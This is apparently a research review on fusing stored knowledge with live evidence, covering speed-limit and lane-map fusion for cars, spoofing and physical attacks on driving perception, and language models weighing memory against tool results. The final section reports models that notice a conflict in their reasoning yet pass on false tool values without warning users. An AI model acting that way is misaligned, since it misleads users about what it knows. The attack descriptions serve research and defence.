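The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the normalisation step of Dempster's rule in several papers, including *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In his example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance to a tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a 1% chance to a tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule gives certainty that the patient has a tumour.

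The same thing can happen with speed limits. If the map puts 0.99 on 50 and 0.01 on 70, and the camera puts 0.99 on 30 and 0.01 on 70, then K is 0.9999. The only nonzero product is the 0.0001 for 70, and normalisation raises it to 1. The car would adopt 70 with complete certainty, although both sources put only 0.01 on it.

Defenders of the rule, including Rolf Haenni in 2005, blame the inputs. The map puts no mass on 30, directly or through "any limit", so it rules 30 out, and the camera rules out 50 in the same way. If both sources were infallible, 70 would be the only limit left and the rule's answer would be correct. The mistake was to describe fallible sources as infallible. If each source is discounted by just 1%, 30 and 50 get about 0.49 each and 70 gets about 0.015. R Project's *Zadeh Example* reworks the medical case along the lines Haenni suggests and finds odds of 50 to 1 against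 the tumour. Milan Daniel adds that Dempster's rule is correct only for independent and reliable inputs, and that users often can't check whether theirs are.

This is a good answer to Zadeh's example, but it depends entirely on the discount rate. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* also criticises the rule for giving one source "dictatorial power". This can happen if, for example, the map puts 0.6 on 50 and 0.4 on the set "30 or 50", while the camera puts 0.9 on 80 and 0.1 on "any limit". K is 0.9. After normalisation, the result is 0.6 on 50 and 0.4 on "30 or 50", exactly what the map supplied. The map excluded 80 beforehand, just as the zeros in the German scheme did. If the map is discounted by 10%, 80 comes out ahead with 0.47.

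The critics prefer a rule called PCR5, which splits each conflicting product between the two values that caused it, in proportion to their masses. In the first example, with 0.8 on 30 and 0.9 on 50, it gives 50 a mass of 0.56 and 30 a mass of 0.42. The car still shows 50, but this narrower margin reflects the conflict better than 0.64 against 0.29.

### A 110 sign and a map that listed 50

In *Navigation and Speed Signs Recognition Fusion for Enhanced Vehicle Location*, Lauffenburger, Bradai and colleagues tried Dempster-Shafer fusion on a real conflict in 2008. Their test car was on a French motorway with a limit of 110 km/h, and its camera read the sign correctly. The navigation system returned 50 km/h because its database marked the area as urban.

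The camera's belief in a limit of 110 was 0.81, with an ignorance of 0.1. The map's belief in a limit of 50 was 0.5, with an ignorance of 0.35. The combined belief in 110 was 0.72, above the 0.6 the system required to accept a limit, so the car adopted the right one. The paper reports that the conflict between the sources fell from 0.855 to 0.30, but this doesn't mean the sources moved closer, since the map still listed 50. Applying Dempster's rule directly to the published beliefs gives a conflict (K) of only about 0.41 and a belief of 0.68 in 110, so the 0.855 apparently comes from a different calculation.

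The camera's reading overrode the map's because a rather arbitrary rule gave the map a high ignorance. For each map value, Lauffenburger and colleagues listed the limits that might be correct when the map is wrong, and added 0.05 of ignorance for each one. A map value of 50 had seven alternatives and so an ignorance of 0.35, while a value of 90 had only two and would have had an ignorance of 0.10. A wrong 90 would therefore have been harder for the same camera to overrule than a wrong 50, whatever the actual error rates of the two entries.

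### The 2011 road tests

Puthon, Nashashibi and Bradai (2011), in *A complete system to determine the speed limit*, tested a system of this kind over 264 km of French roads. Its map component estimated its own reliability from four indicators: how certain the car's position was, how accurately the mapmaker had drawn the road, the road's class, and whether route guidance was on. A low score moved mass from particular limits to "any limit". None of the indicators measured the age of the stored limit, so the discount could account for an uncertain position but not for a recent change of limit.

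The first version often adopted signs that didn't apply to the car, such as those for a motorway exit. The second version could recognise the small plates that restrict the signs above them to an exit, and it tracked the lane markings to work out whether the car had left the main road. The table shows the share of kilometres with the correct limit. Drives 4a and 4b followed the same route on a sunny and a cloudy day.

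| Drive | Map alone | Camera alone, before | Fusion, before | Camera alone, after | Fusion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (64.7 km, nearly all motorway) | 81% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 86% |
| 2 (20.3 km, mostly city) | 98% | 74% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 3 (124.1 km, mostly motorway) | 69% | 48% | 60% | 45% | 74% |
| 4a (54.9 km, no motorway, sunny) | 65% | 45% | 56% | 69% | 84% |
| 4b (same route, cloudy) | 27% | not reported | not reported | 17% | 87% |

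Before the improvement, fusing the camera with the map did worse than the map alone on every drive for which both figures exist. Over drives 1 to 4a, the map was right for 73% of the total distance and fusion for 63%. After the improvement, fusion reached 81% and equalled or beat the map on every drive.

The camera's own score explains little of fusion's gain. On drive 1 the camera gained one point and fusion gained 19, while on drive 3 the camera lost three points and fusion gained 14. The camera alone does badly on such roads partly because many French speed limits have no sign. In fusion, a missing reading does little harm because the map fills the gap, but a confident reading of an exit sign does much more harm because it can override a correct map. The improvement probably removed many of those readings.

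Drive 4b has the most striking figures and is the hardest to interpret. If the map was right for 27% of the distance and the camera for 17%, at least one of them was right for no more than 44% of it. A system that only chose between their answers couldn't have reached 87%. It must have gained from something else, perhaps its memory of earlier limits or a limit that neither source ranked first but both partly supported. The paper doesn't explain this, or why clouds would cut the map's score from 65% to 27%. The other four drives are better evidence that fusion helped, with gains over the map of 0 to 19 points.

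These are old results from a few hundred kilometres of driving with a 2011 camera. Only drive 2 reached the 90% of distance that European rules now require, and van der Laan and colleagues describe combining a camera with a map as typical of current cars that meet this level.

Another project collected true speed limits over more than 15,000 km in five European countries and used them to compare four priority schemes and Dempster-Shafer fusion as ways of combining a map and a camera. The engineers concluded that combining the sources can significantly increase the share of distance with the correct limit. Since most of the methods were priority schemes, this supports using two sources more than it supports weighting them.

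### Keeping the conflict

Normalisation discards K, although a high K is a useful sign that one source is faulty. A later variant of the theory, the transferable belief model, skips normalisation and keeps K as mass that belongs to no value. *Fusing navigation and vision information with the Transferable Belief Model* (Daniel and Lauffenburger, 2014) applies this model to speed limits and lets the assistant remain undecided when the conflict is high. In the first example, the car would keep 0.72 as conflict, against 0.18 for 50 and 0.08 for 30, and could display a question mark.

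Schumann, Wodtko and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning*, pass the conflict on to the route-planning software. They simulated a car with two lidars, one misaligned by 5°, so the two placed the same parked cars and lamp posts in different spots. The position error grows with distance, from about 0.4 m at 5 m to 1.7 m at 20 m.

A common way to fuse such readings on a floor grid is to multiply the sensors' probabilities that a cell is free, then subtract the product from 1 to get the probability that it is occupied. If one lidar gives a 0.9 probability that the cell is occupied and the other gives 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The second lidar's evidence that the cell is free has slightly raised the estimate that it is occupied, and the fused number no longer shows that the sensors disagreed.

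Schumann and colleagues store belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately for each cell. They label a cell with strong evidence on both sides "conflicting" instead of "occupied". The planner may route through such cells with an added penalty, but the car has to approach cautiously and may not drive over them. Once a conflicting cell is within 5 m, the planner treats it as occupied.

In one simulated scene, a car with one lidar turned out of line had to pass through a narrow gap. With ordinary fusion the gap looked blocked, and the planner searched for a way round. With conflict labels the car drove towards the gap, the error shrank as the car got closer, and it passed through. When the lidar was shifted sideways instead, the error stayed the same at every distance, and the car made the same plan as under ordinary fusion. Looking again from closer resolves some conflicts, and trying it does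 little harm when it doesn't.

The system also computes a degradation score, the share of obstacle cells near the car that are in conflict, with closer cells counting more. Schumann and colleagues recommend reacting when the score exceeds 0.1. But the 5° error scored only about 0.09 in one scene, while two correctly mounted lidars with low resolution scored about 0.07 beside some thin fences. The score rises with the size of the error, but a single threshold would not easily distinguish a badly mounted sensor from a fence.

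### Counting the same evidence twice

Both methods assume that the errors in each new piece of evidence are independent. Suppose the camera in the repainted line example delivers ten frames that all place the line at 0.5 m. If the errors are independent, the average of the frames has a variance of 0.004, the camera's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.71, and the estimate moves to 0.36 m. If all ten frames share one error, for example because the camera is mounted slightly crooked, they contain no more information than one frame, and the weight should stay at 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6 between the frames' errors, the weight should be about 0.28.

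Belief masses also grow when the same evidence is counted repeatedly. If the camera's 0.8 on 30 is counted three times, it grows to 0.992. Combining it with the map's 0.9 on 50 then gives 0.93 for 30 instead of 0.64 for 50, without any new evidence. Puthon and colleagues increased the belief in a sign with the number of successive frames in which the software recognised it. This filters out brief errors, but it also increases the belief in a route sign that the software misreads as a speed limit in every frame.

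Double counting can also favour the map. If the supplier built the map from recordings by the same kind of camera, the fused estimate will be more confident than the sources justify.

When nobody knows how dependent two sources are, engineers can use covariance intersection, which combines them without overstating certainty, however dependent they are. For a single number such as the position of a lane line, its most precise result is the value from the source with the smaller variance, which in the example is the map's 0 m. The method then amounts to choosing one source by its stated precision, so it protects the car only if that precision is stated accurately.

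### Spoofed satellite positions

Fusing several sources is supposed to protect a car when one of them is wrong. Shen and colleagues tested this on the positioning software in Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system then used in robotaxis in China. The software combines satellite positioning, motion sensors and a lidar system that matches laser scans to a stored HD map. The attack was satellite spoofing, in which a nearby transmitter replaces the satellite signals with false ones.

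Fusion usually limited the damage. Even when Shen and colleagues searched for the most effective attack at each moment, 71% of the results moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm, while pushing a car off the road takes over 90 cm. But in a few cases the error grew past two metres, because sensor noise and inaccuracies in the algorithms had already made the filter's position estimate uncertain. P was then large, so the false satellite position received a high weight and pulled the estimate towards it. Eventually the filter rejected the genuine sources, which Shen and colleagues call a "take-over effect".

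The reversal comes from the surprise test. Suppose the estimate has drifted to 1 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, while the lidar correctly gives 0 m with the same standard deviation. The test value is 1 / 0.02 = 50, far above 3.84, so the gate discards the correct reading. This happens because the gate compares each reading with the filter's current estimate, even when that estimate is wrong.

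For each of six recorded drives, Shen and colleagues found attack settings that, given up to two minutes, would have taken the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. With settings chosen in advance, the success rates were 84% and 81%. The attack assumed a pursuing vehicle that could track the target's position precisely. Baidu may well have changed its software since 2020.

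The damage was possible because, in the designs that Shen and colleagues describe, the perception system only looks for obstacles and no other component checks whether the car is leaving its lane. A separate check could compare the lane lines that the camera detects with those that the map predicts for the estimated position. It would have to sit outside the filter, so that the gate couldn't reject it. It would raise a false alarm wherever a road crew had moved the lines since the last map update.

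## Learned fusion of maps and sensors

In the fusion methods above, an engineer has to specify each source's reliability as a variance or a belief mass. A neural network can learn this from examples instead. It receives an old map and the current camera or lidar data and outputs a new map, and training adjusts the network to make its output match the real road.

### How an old map enters the network

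These systems build on online mapping, in which a network draws lane lines, road edges and crossings from sensor data alone. The first part of the network combines the images from all the cameras into one top-down view. The second part has a fixed number of slots, 50 in the widely used MapTRv2. Each slot collects evidence from the top-down view and outputs either one map element, described by 20 points and a type, or "nothing here".

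MapEX, the system in *Mind the map!* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023), fills some of these slots from an old map. It places 20 evenly spaced points along each old element and writes each point as two coordinates, three digits that mark it as a lane divider, a crossing or a road edge, and then zeros. An old map with 15 elements would fill 15 of the 50 slots and leave 35 for anything new. The network then refines all the slots using the sensor data, so it can move an old line, drop it or add another.

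The network did not reliably learn to use the old map elements by itself. During training, Sun and colleagues therefore fixed which real element each old one had to reproduce, as long as the two were less than a metre apart on average. The old map contained the road edges exactly, but without this step the network scored below 80 out of 100 on them in two of three training runs, compared with nearly 100 when the step was included.

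The score is average precision, which rewards a network for finding real elements and penalises it for predicting false ones. A predicted line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the true one, usually 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres, and the results for these distances are averaged.

Sun and colleagues had no real outdated maps to train on, so they damaged correct ones in five ways. The table gives the scores on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings.

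| Old map | Old map alone | Sensors alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road edges only | 54.7 | 61.4 | 76.2 |
| Each element shifted, with a standard deviation of 1 m | 69.5 | 61.4 | 84.8 |
| Each point shifted separately, with a standard deviation of 5 m | 43.5 | 61.4 | 70.9 |
| "Outdated": half the dividers and crossings deleted, false crossings added, the map slightly warped | 73.3 | 61.4 | 85.9 |
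| Outdated half the time, otherwise correct | 85.9 | 61.4 | 93.1 |

Using both sources was better than using either alone in every row, even when the old map was very poor, so a rule that always adopted one source's whole map could not have matched this. However, much of the gain came from undamaged parts of the map, because the "outdated" maps kept all their road edges. In that test, the network's score on edges rose from 62.4 with sensors alone to 99.1 with both sources, while its score on crossings rose only from 59.8 to 74.1.

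### Systems from 2025 and 2026

*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Alibaba's logistics company Cainiao, sorts the slots into old elements that still match the road, old elements that no longer exist and new elements. Its network also estimates the uncertainty of each point's position. A server combines the maps from several drives past the same place and gives more weight to the more certain points, as a Kalman filter would, but with learned variances.

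On straight roads, RTMap's map scored 45.6 on the second drive and 57.6 on the third. Without the uncertainty estimates, it scored 50.7 on the third. The best earlier method in the comparison, which did not use a map from previous drives, averaged 39.9. The test covered only 15 clips. Ignoring outdated elements also reduced the average sideways error in the car's estimate of its own position from 16.3 to 12.5 cm.

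RTMap was much worse at recognising that a road had changed. On recordings of real changes, it correctly classified 48.9% of changed cases and 66.0% of unchanged ones. Its mean was 57.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Lambert and Hays's best detector, which used only the front view, had a mean of 73%.

*ReSMap* (2026) uses satellite images as the stored source. It mixes satellite and camera data according to the network's confidence in each, then a learned gate adjusts the balance for each part of the map. It outperformed earlier systems both when its cameras worked and when they failed. Satellite images are a useful backup because they don't fail when the cameras do, but the network's confidence in an image is a poor guide to whether the image is current. A sharp satellite image of last year's lane markings could produce a very confident prediction. *ReSMap* warns that the method works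 less well when there are new markings or roadworks since the image was taken.

*NavMapFusion* (2025) starts from coarse navigation maps. It argues that networks that combine maps and sensor data deterministically have difficulty discarding stale information, so it uses a diffusion process, which builds its output by removing noise in steps. These systems' scores can't be ranked against one another because the tests used different roads, ranges and stored data.

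### Why networks copy the map

Suppose a stretch of road has 100 map elements, two of which have changed. A network that copies the old map gets 98 right. A network that ignores the map and draws 90 elements correctly from its sensors probably gets both changed ones right. Training and average test scores favour the first network, although it misses the two elements for which the car needed its sensors.

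Bateman, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, measured this at the self-driving company Nuro. They collected 1,240 scenes in places where the road had really changed. They gave the networks Nuro's 2020 map and scored the predictions against its 2023 map. The table shows how the damage in the training maps affected the scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

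| Damage to the maps used in training | Score on invented changes | Score on real changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 82.4 |
| Slight damage of several kinds | 99.3 | 85.7 |
| The same, with larger errors in the car's position (best on real changes) | 99.4 | 86.5 |
| The same as the second row, but with 80% of elements deleted | 60.1 | 60.7 |

The network trained on undamaged maps reproduced the old map and still scored 82.4, because most elements had not changed even in these scenes. The best training method added only 4.1 points, less than a quarter of what copying had lost. The network trained with most of the map deleted also failed to make good use of its sensors, and it scored lower than the network that copied the map.

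Bateman and colleagues' examples are more worrying than the averages. Their network correctly redrew driveways and kerbs that had moved. But where a road crew had added a median strip at a junction or built a new road, the network's output stayed close to the old map. These are large changes, and a car following the old layout could end up on the wrong side of the median.

How the map enters the network may also matter. Bateman and colleagues first supplied it as an extra source beside the sensor data, but the network failed basic tests of whether it could fit its training examples, so they put the map in the slots instead, as MapEX does. In *ArgoTweak*, Wild, Valencia and Jensfelt (2025) compared the two designs and found the slots more stable but the extra source better for large changes. Starting a slot as an old lane line probably makes that line easier to keep than to remove.

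### Training on realistic changes

Real road changes affect several elements together. For example, when a city adds a bus lane, it may move the kerb, repaint the lines and change which lanes connect. Random damage to a map doesn't have this structure, and scripted edits have little of it.

Wild and colleagues therefore edited maps by hand to resemble real changes. Their dataset, ArgoTweak, uses recordings from *Trust, but Verify*, with 697 for training and 111 for testing. The test recordings have real outdated maps, and the team drew the correct new versions. A network trained on scripted edits lost 36.0 points of accuracy in detecting changes when it moved from scripted test maps to real ones. A network trained on the hand-made edits lost 3.5 points.

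A small loss doesn't mean that the second network was good at detecting changes. Its mean accuracy in the paper's detailed comparison was 64.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The same comparison scored changed and unchanged elements separately:

| Elements | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 78.8 |
| Unchanged | 78.5 |
| Changed | 14.0 |

The scoring is strict, since a changed element counts only if the network draws it correctly and recognises that it has changed. Even so, the overall score of 78.8 does not reveal the 14.0 for changed elements. When Wild and colleagues trained networks on four kinds of damaged map, the overall scores were all between 71.5 and 77.7, although the networks behaved very differently. Those trained on random noise made only small corrections to shapes, while the one trained on scripted edits concentrated on lane markings. A buyer who compared such systems by their overall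 scores would learn very little about how they handle a changed road.

### Stored knowledge without a map

A network that receives no map still has stored knowledge, because it learned during training what roads usually look like. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that scored 48.8 on the public dataset it was trained on and 13.0 on their university campus, where the roads and cameras were different. Further training on campus recordings raised the campus score to 56.9, but the test recordings came from the same four areas as the training ones, so the network may have partly memorised those roads.

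Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that online mapping networks tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images. At a fork, where one edge turns off and the other continues straight, they sometimes draw two straight edges and leave out the turning. Without any interference, MapTR did this in about a third of 100 asymmetric scenes, and VectorMapNet did it in 60 of them.

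An attacker can make the error more likely by shining a bright light at the car's cameras from the roadside or putting up a board with a specially designed pattern. Lou and colleagues tried two attacks on recorded scenes. One made a turning look like a straight road, and the other made the road edge appear to turn off too early. They then passed the false maps to route-planning software.

| Effect on planning in 100 asymmetric scenes | No attack | Light | Board |
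|---|---|---|---|
| The planner could not reach at least one destination point (straightened road) | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| A planned path crossed the real road edge (early turn) | 10% | 27% | 21% |

The first column matters as much as the others, because the maps were already bad enough to block a route in 27% of scenes. Part of the attack's effect did not depend on the symmetry habit. A search that tried random positions for the light, without using knowledge of the habit, raised the share of paths crossing the road edge from 10% to 22%.

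The team repeated the attacks on a test car at eight real sites. The network drew a straight road at all eight with the light and at seven with the board, though it had made the same mistake at one site without an attack. The early-turn attack worked at only three sites with the light and two with the board. These tests checked the maps the network drew, so the planning figures come only from recorded data. Adding lidar reduced the attacks' effect but did not eliminate it, and further training on asymmetric roads made the network harder to fool.

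None of the attacked networks used a stored map. A correct map would have shown the turning, and a network that combined it with the camera images might have resisted the attack. But a network that kept every mapped turning, whatever its cameras detected, would also keep one that the city had closed.

### What companies say about their maps

Public statements from companies are much vaguer than these studies. Waymo (2026) says its sixth-generation system uses machine-learned models to "dynamically optimize the performance of every sensing component". The statement covers cameras, radar and lidar but doesn't explain how the car weighs them against a stored map. The recall after the Phoenix pole crash is better evidence that the map matters, because Waymo corrected the map as well as the software.

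Much of the information about other companies is second-hand. Lou and colleagues list Mobileye, XPeng and Li Auto among the firms that have adopted online mapping, along with the map suppliers TomTom and Baidu Maps. A company that adopts online mapping may still keep a stored map and use online mapping to update it. Sun and colleagues write that even "map-free" systems tend to use ordinary navigation maps, and cite a 2019 post by the British company Wayve. Tesla's manual shows that its cars use map data to display speed limits, but this reveals little about how they choose a lane.

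Nuro's paper is more informative because it includes test results. The company maintained an HD map from 2020 to 2023 and collected new data where the road had changed substantially. Nuro's engineers concluded that the gap between invented and real changes limits the usefulness of current networks that take an old map as input. The paper dates from 2024, and Nuro's practice may have changed since.

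### Learned weights or a stated rule

The best argument for learned fusion is that the right choice depends on details of the scene that a short rule can't capture. For example, if the camera misses a mapped lane line, the line may be gone or just hidden behind a parked van. A map-first rule keeps the line in both cases and a camera-first rule drops it in both, but a network can learn to recognize when a van is blocking the view. *NavMapFusion* points out that both kinds of conflict occur, and that errors in real maps are too uneven for hand-written rules to be reliable.

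The argument for a rule is that an engineer can say in advance what the car will do. A map-first car will follow the old layout on every changed road, so the company can limit where it drives or pay for faster updates. Nobody could have said in advance what Nuro's network would do. It followed its sensors where a kerb had moved and the old map where a median had appeared, and only testing revealed the difference. A test set covers only the kinds of change that somebody has collected.

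A fixed rule can be combined with learned fusion. Sun and colleagues tested a version of MapEX with a change detector, which outputs the stored map exactly if the detector finds no change and the network's version otherwise. The rule made the system more predictable and barely lowered its score, from 93.1 to 93.0. *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating 3D maps, similarly notes that a network can learn to update a map without explicit change detection, but that a separate detector is often useful in practice.

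Such a rule is only as reliable as its detector, and the damaged maps in that test were much easier to recognise than real changes. With a detector like RTMap's, which missed about half of the real changes, the car would use the outdated map whenever the detector missed one. The advantage is that the company could measure the detector's miss rate separately, instead of inferring from an overall score how often the network copies the map.

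A company could also limit what the network is allowed to change. For example, it might let the network remove drivable space from the stored map but require confirmation from a person or from other cars before adding any. Where the stored map is correct, this would block the early-turn attack, which moves the road edge outwards. It would not stop the attack that hides a turning, but that attack makes the car miss its route rather than drive across the kerb. However, the car would treat a widened road as narrow until it got confirmation of the change, and if crews had moved a road sideways, the car could have very little space to drive in.

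## How language models weigh memory against tool results

A language model, like a mapping network, learns from examples how to combine stored knowledge with new input. Some developers add a written rule, such as an instruction to base every answer on tool outputs. Without such a rule, the model has no stated order of precedence, and it may keep its remembered answer in one conversation and abandon it in the next. The choice depends on how well the model knows the fact, how the prompt presents the other source and what the task is.

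### Why earlier studies disagreed

Early experiments on this question gave opposite answers. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with wrong ones and found that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages that supported a false answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such experiments put the models in different situations:

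- The model reads one document and answers. The quality of the document matters most here. If only the name in a passage is wrong, the other details still fit the original person, which hints at an error.
- The model has already given its own answer when it meets a document that contradicts it. How well it knows the fact then matters most.
- The instructions name the source to use, which can outweigh everything else.

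Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a film, showing them a sentence with a false answer to each one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the false answer. Subjects count as obscure or well known based on their Wikipedia page views. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions.

| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
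|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time when the prompt only included a claim that the model had given a particular answer earlier. The rate fell to 84.0% when the model really had given that answer in an earlier turn.

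These figures measure which source the models preferred, not how often they were right. The sentence was always false, but without it the models answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly, so a model that kept its own answer was often wrong too. Some of the false answers were absurd. For example, one named an ancient Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied the task while keeping the conflict the same. They first identified what each of six models believed, counting an answer as a belief only if the model gave it under several phrasings. They then supplied a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model believed that a boulder had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the cause was the planet's gravity in the plausible passage and a dance party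 in the absurd one.

Conflict made little difference when the task was to copy a sentence from the passage. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory alone, its accuracy was 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% if the contradiction was absurd. When it had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with its memory. In both question-answering tasks, GPT-5.2 drew on the source it was told not to use.

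GPT-5.5 was much better at resisting a document's claims when Jeripity Venkata told it to use its own knowledge. The prompt warned that the document, which was a single sentence, might contain errors. Sun and colleagues used full passages with plausible answers from published sources, some of which may well have been right. They also found that models relied on a passage more when it was repeated, and that the remaining errors favoured whichever answer appeared most often. Several copies of one claim can therefore influence a model much as several separate sources would.

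A model that grades answers may instead favor its memory over the reference answer it is given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models mark answers against a reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. On science questions, GPT-4o's marking accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The loss nearly disappeared when the new reference matched what the model believed, so the models understood the grading task but let their own beliefs interfere with it.

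### MemToC

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) describes a conflict-injection test built from 542 factual questions, each with a verified answer and a plausible wrong answer of the same type, such as another year or person. A model first answers without a tool and has to give its best guess. It then gets the same question with a correct tool result, a wrong one, an error message or no result. Combining the questions with these four conditions and three wordings of the instructions gives 6,504 test episodes.

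They ran the test on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of these were trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The table shows how those four behaved in each case.

| Model's own answer | Tool result | Right response | What the four models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | give that answer | no conflict to settle |
| right | wrong | keep its own answer | kept it in 6.5 to 17.1% of cases |
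| wrong | right | follow the tool | followed it in 86.0 to 93.1% |
| wrong | wrong | reject both, report the conflict and abstain | repeated the tool's value in 78.4 to 86.0% |

A strict tool-first rule would give 0%, 100% and 100% in the bottom three rows, and the models came close. They may be even worse at keeping a correct answer than these results suggest, because the test made them commit to a guess they might not offer in ordinary use. The fifth model, a Llama without instruction training, had too few usable questions under two of the wordings for a fair comparison.

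Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had adopted a wrong tool result, and none of the responses mentioned that the result conflicted with the model's stored knowledge. When annotators judged 100 conflict scenarios, they generally preferred an assistant that reported the conflict to one that picked a source without mentioning the conflict.

The models' rankings depended on how the instructions were worded. Across three versions of the instructions, the share of correct answers that a model kept varied by 7 to 15 points, about as much as most differences between models. Qwen kept the highest share under one wording and the lowest under another. Llama also followed correct tool results 9.3 points less often without the line stating that the model could not call the tool again, although that line contained no information about the tool's reliability.

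The format of the result mattered for two of the five models. When Varlamov and colleagues presented the same wrong value as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, Qwen adopted it 35 points less often and Llama 11 points less often. A developer who tests a model only with retrieved passages could therefore underestimate how readily it accepts tool output.

The cases in MemToC are constructed, so they can't be used to estimate how often each one arises. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, estimated this by asking seven models the same benchmark questions twice, once with memory alone and once with tools alone. GPT-4o's two answers differed on 14.1% of questions. In about half of those conflicts only the tool answer was right, and in about a fifth only the memory answer was. For QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, the answers differed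 on 75.4% of questions. Only the tool answer was right in 7% of those conflicts, and only the memory answer in 44%. A tool-first rule would therefore suit GPT-4o but harm QwQ. Part of the reason may be that a model can get a wrong answer from a working tool by misusing it, for instance by passing it the wrong arguments.

### Larger and newer models

Varlamov and colleagues tested one larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. When a wrong tool result contradicted its correct answer, it kept that answer in 21% of cases, and it followed a correct tool in 96%. Both rates were slightly better than the small models'. But it abstained after only 44% of tool errors, compared with 74 to 99% for the small models.

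Among small models, larger ones may defer to tools more. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a prediction tool that sorts research papers by subject. Among Qwen2.5 models able to use the tool, the share of answers that matched the tool's rose from about 60% at 1.5 billion parameters to 98% at 7 billion. The tool could also supply an anomaly score that flagged likely mistakes, but in 83% of queries the 7-billion-parameter model made only one call, for the predicted label. The prompt encouraged the agents to consult tools, so the experiment measures how they used the results, not whether they would have consulted the tools without encouragement.

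The best evidence on 2026 models comes from Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They rewrote search results so that they supported a plausible false answer, then counted how often an agent adopted that answer on questions it could answer correctly without searching. Across 14 models the average was 56.4%. On a smaller set of 90 questions, stronger models did better but still gave way often:

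| Model | Correct answers replaced by the false one | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.3% | 14 to 55% |
| Grok 4.6 | 34.9% | 24 to 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.5% | 24 to 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.0% | 26 to 54% |

MemToC's small models replaced most of their correct answers. Models like these also tend to replace correct answers, but not at the exact rates MemToC found. The intervals are too wide to rank the four models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. Adopting the false answer was sometimes reasonable, because a search returns up to five results, and when several web pages agree against a person's memory, the pages are usually right.

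Yang and colleagues had agents solve calculations with a code tool and altered the numbers that the tool returned. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool, but when the tool returned a false number, the model adopted it on 60.2% of the problems it had solved unaided. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 7.1% and Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 4.7%. On average, six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. The models' access to the tool also differed between these two conditions, so the source of the numbers may not explain the whole gap.

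In one case from *AgentAbstain*, a tool returned a spatially impossible verdict, and none of eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, challenged it.

Models often detect that something is wrong and still pass on the false value. The Escalate scores showed the same gap in agents given contradictory passages. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-235B in runs where it adopted a false number from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of these runs and the correct number in 64%, but the final answer warned the user in only 7%. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. Without Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of its search cases, the figure was 1.5%.

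### Comparing confidence with and without the document

A model could weigh its sources by reliability if its confidence in each answer could be measured. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measures confidence using the probability a language model assigns to each token, a word or piece of a word, as it writes. Software asks the model the question twice, with and without the document, and keeps the answer whose tokens had the higher average probability.

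The raw probabilities favour the document, because an answer the model can copy from a page is easy to predict. Wu and colleagues therefore compared percentiles. Suppose the model's remembered answer has a probability of 0.80, higher than 70% of its other remembered answers, and its answer from the document has a probability of 0.95, higher than only 40% of its other document answers. The percentile comparison selects the remembered answer, despite its lower raw probability.

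They tested this on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, with documents that were sometimes correct and sometimes altered. GPT-4o was right in 61.5% of the cases where only one source was right. The raw comparison raised this to 69.3%, and the percentile comparison to 75.4%.

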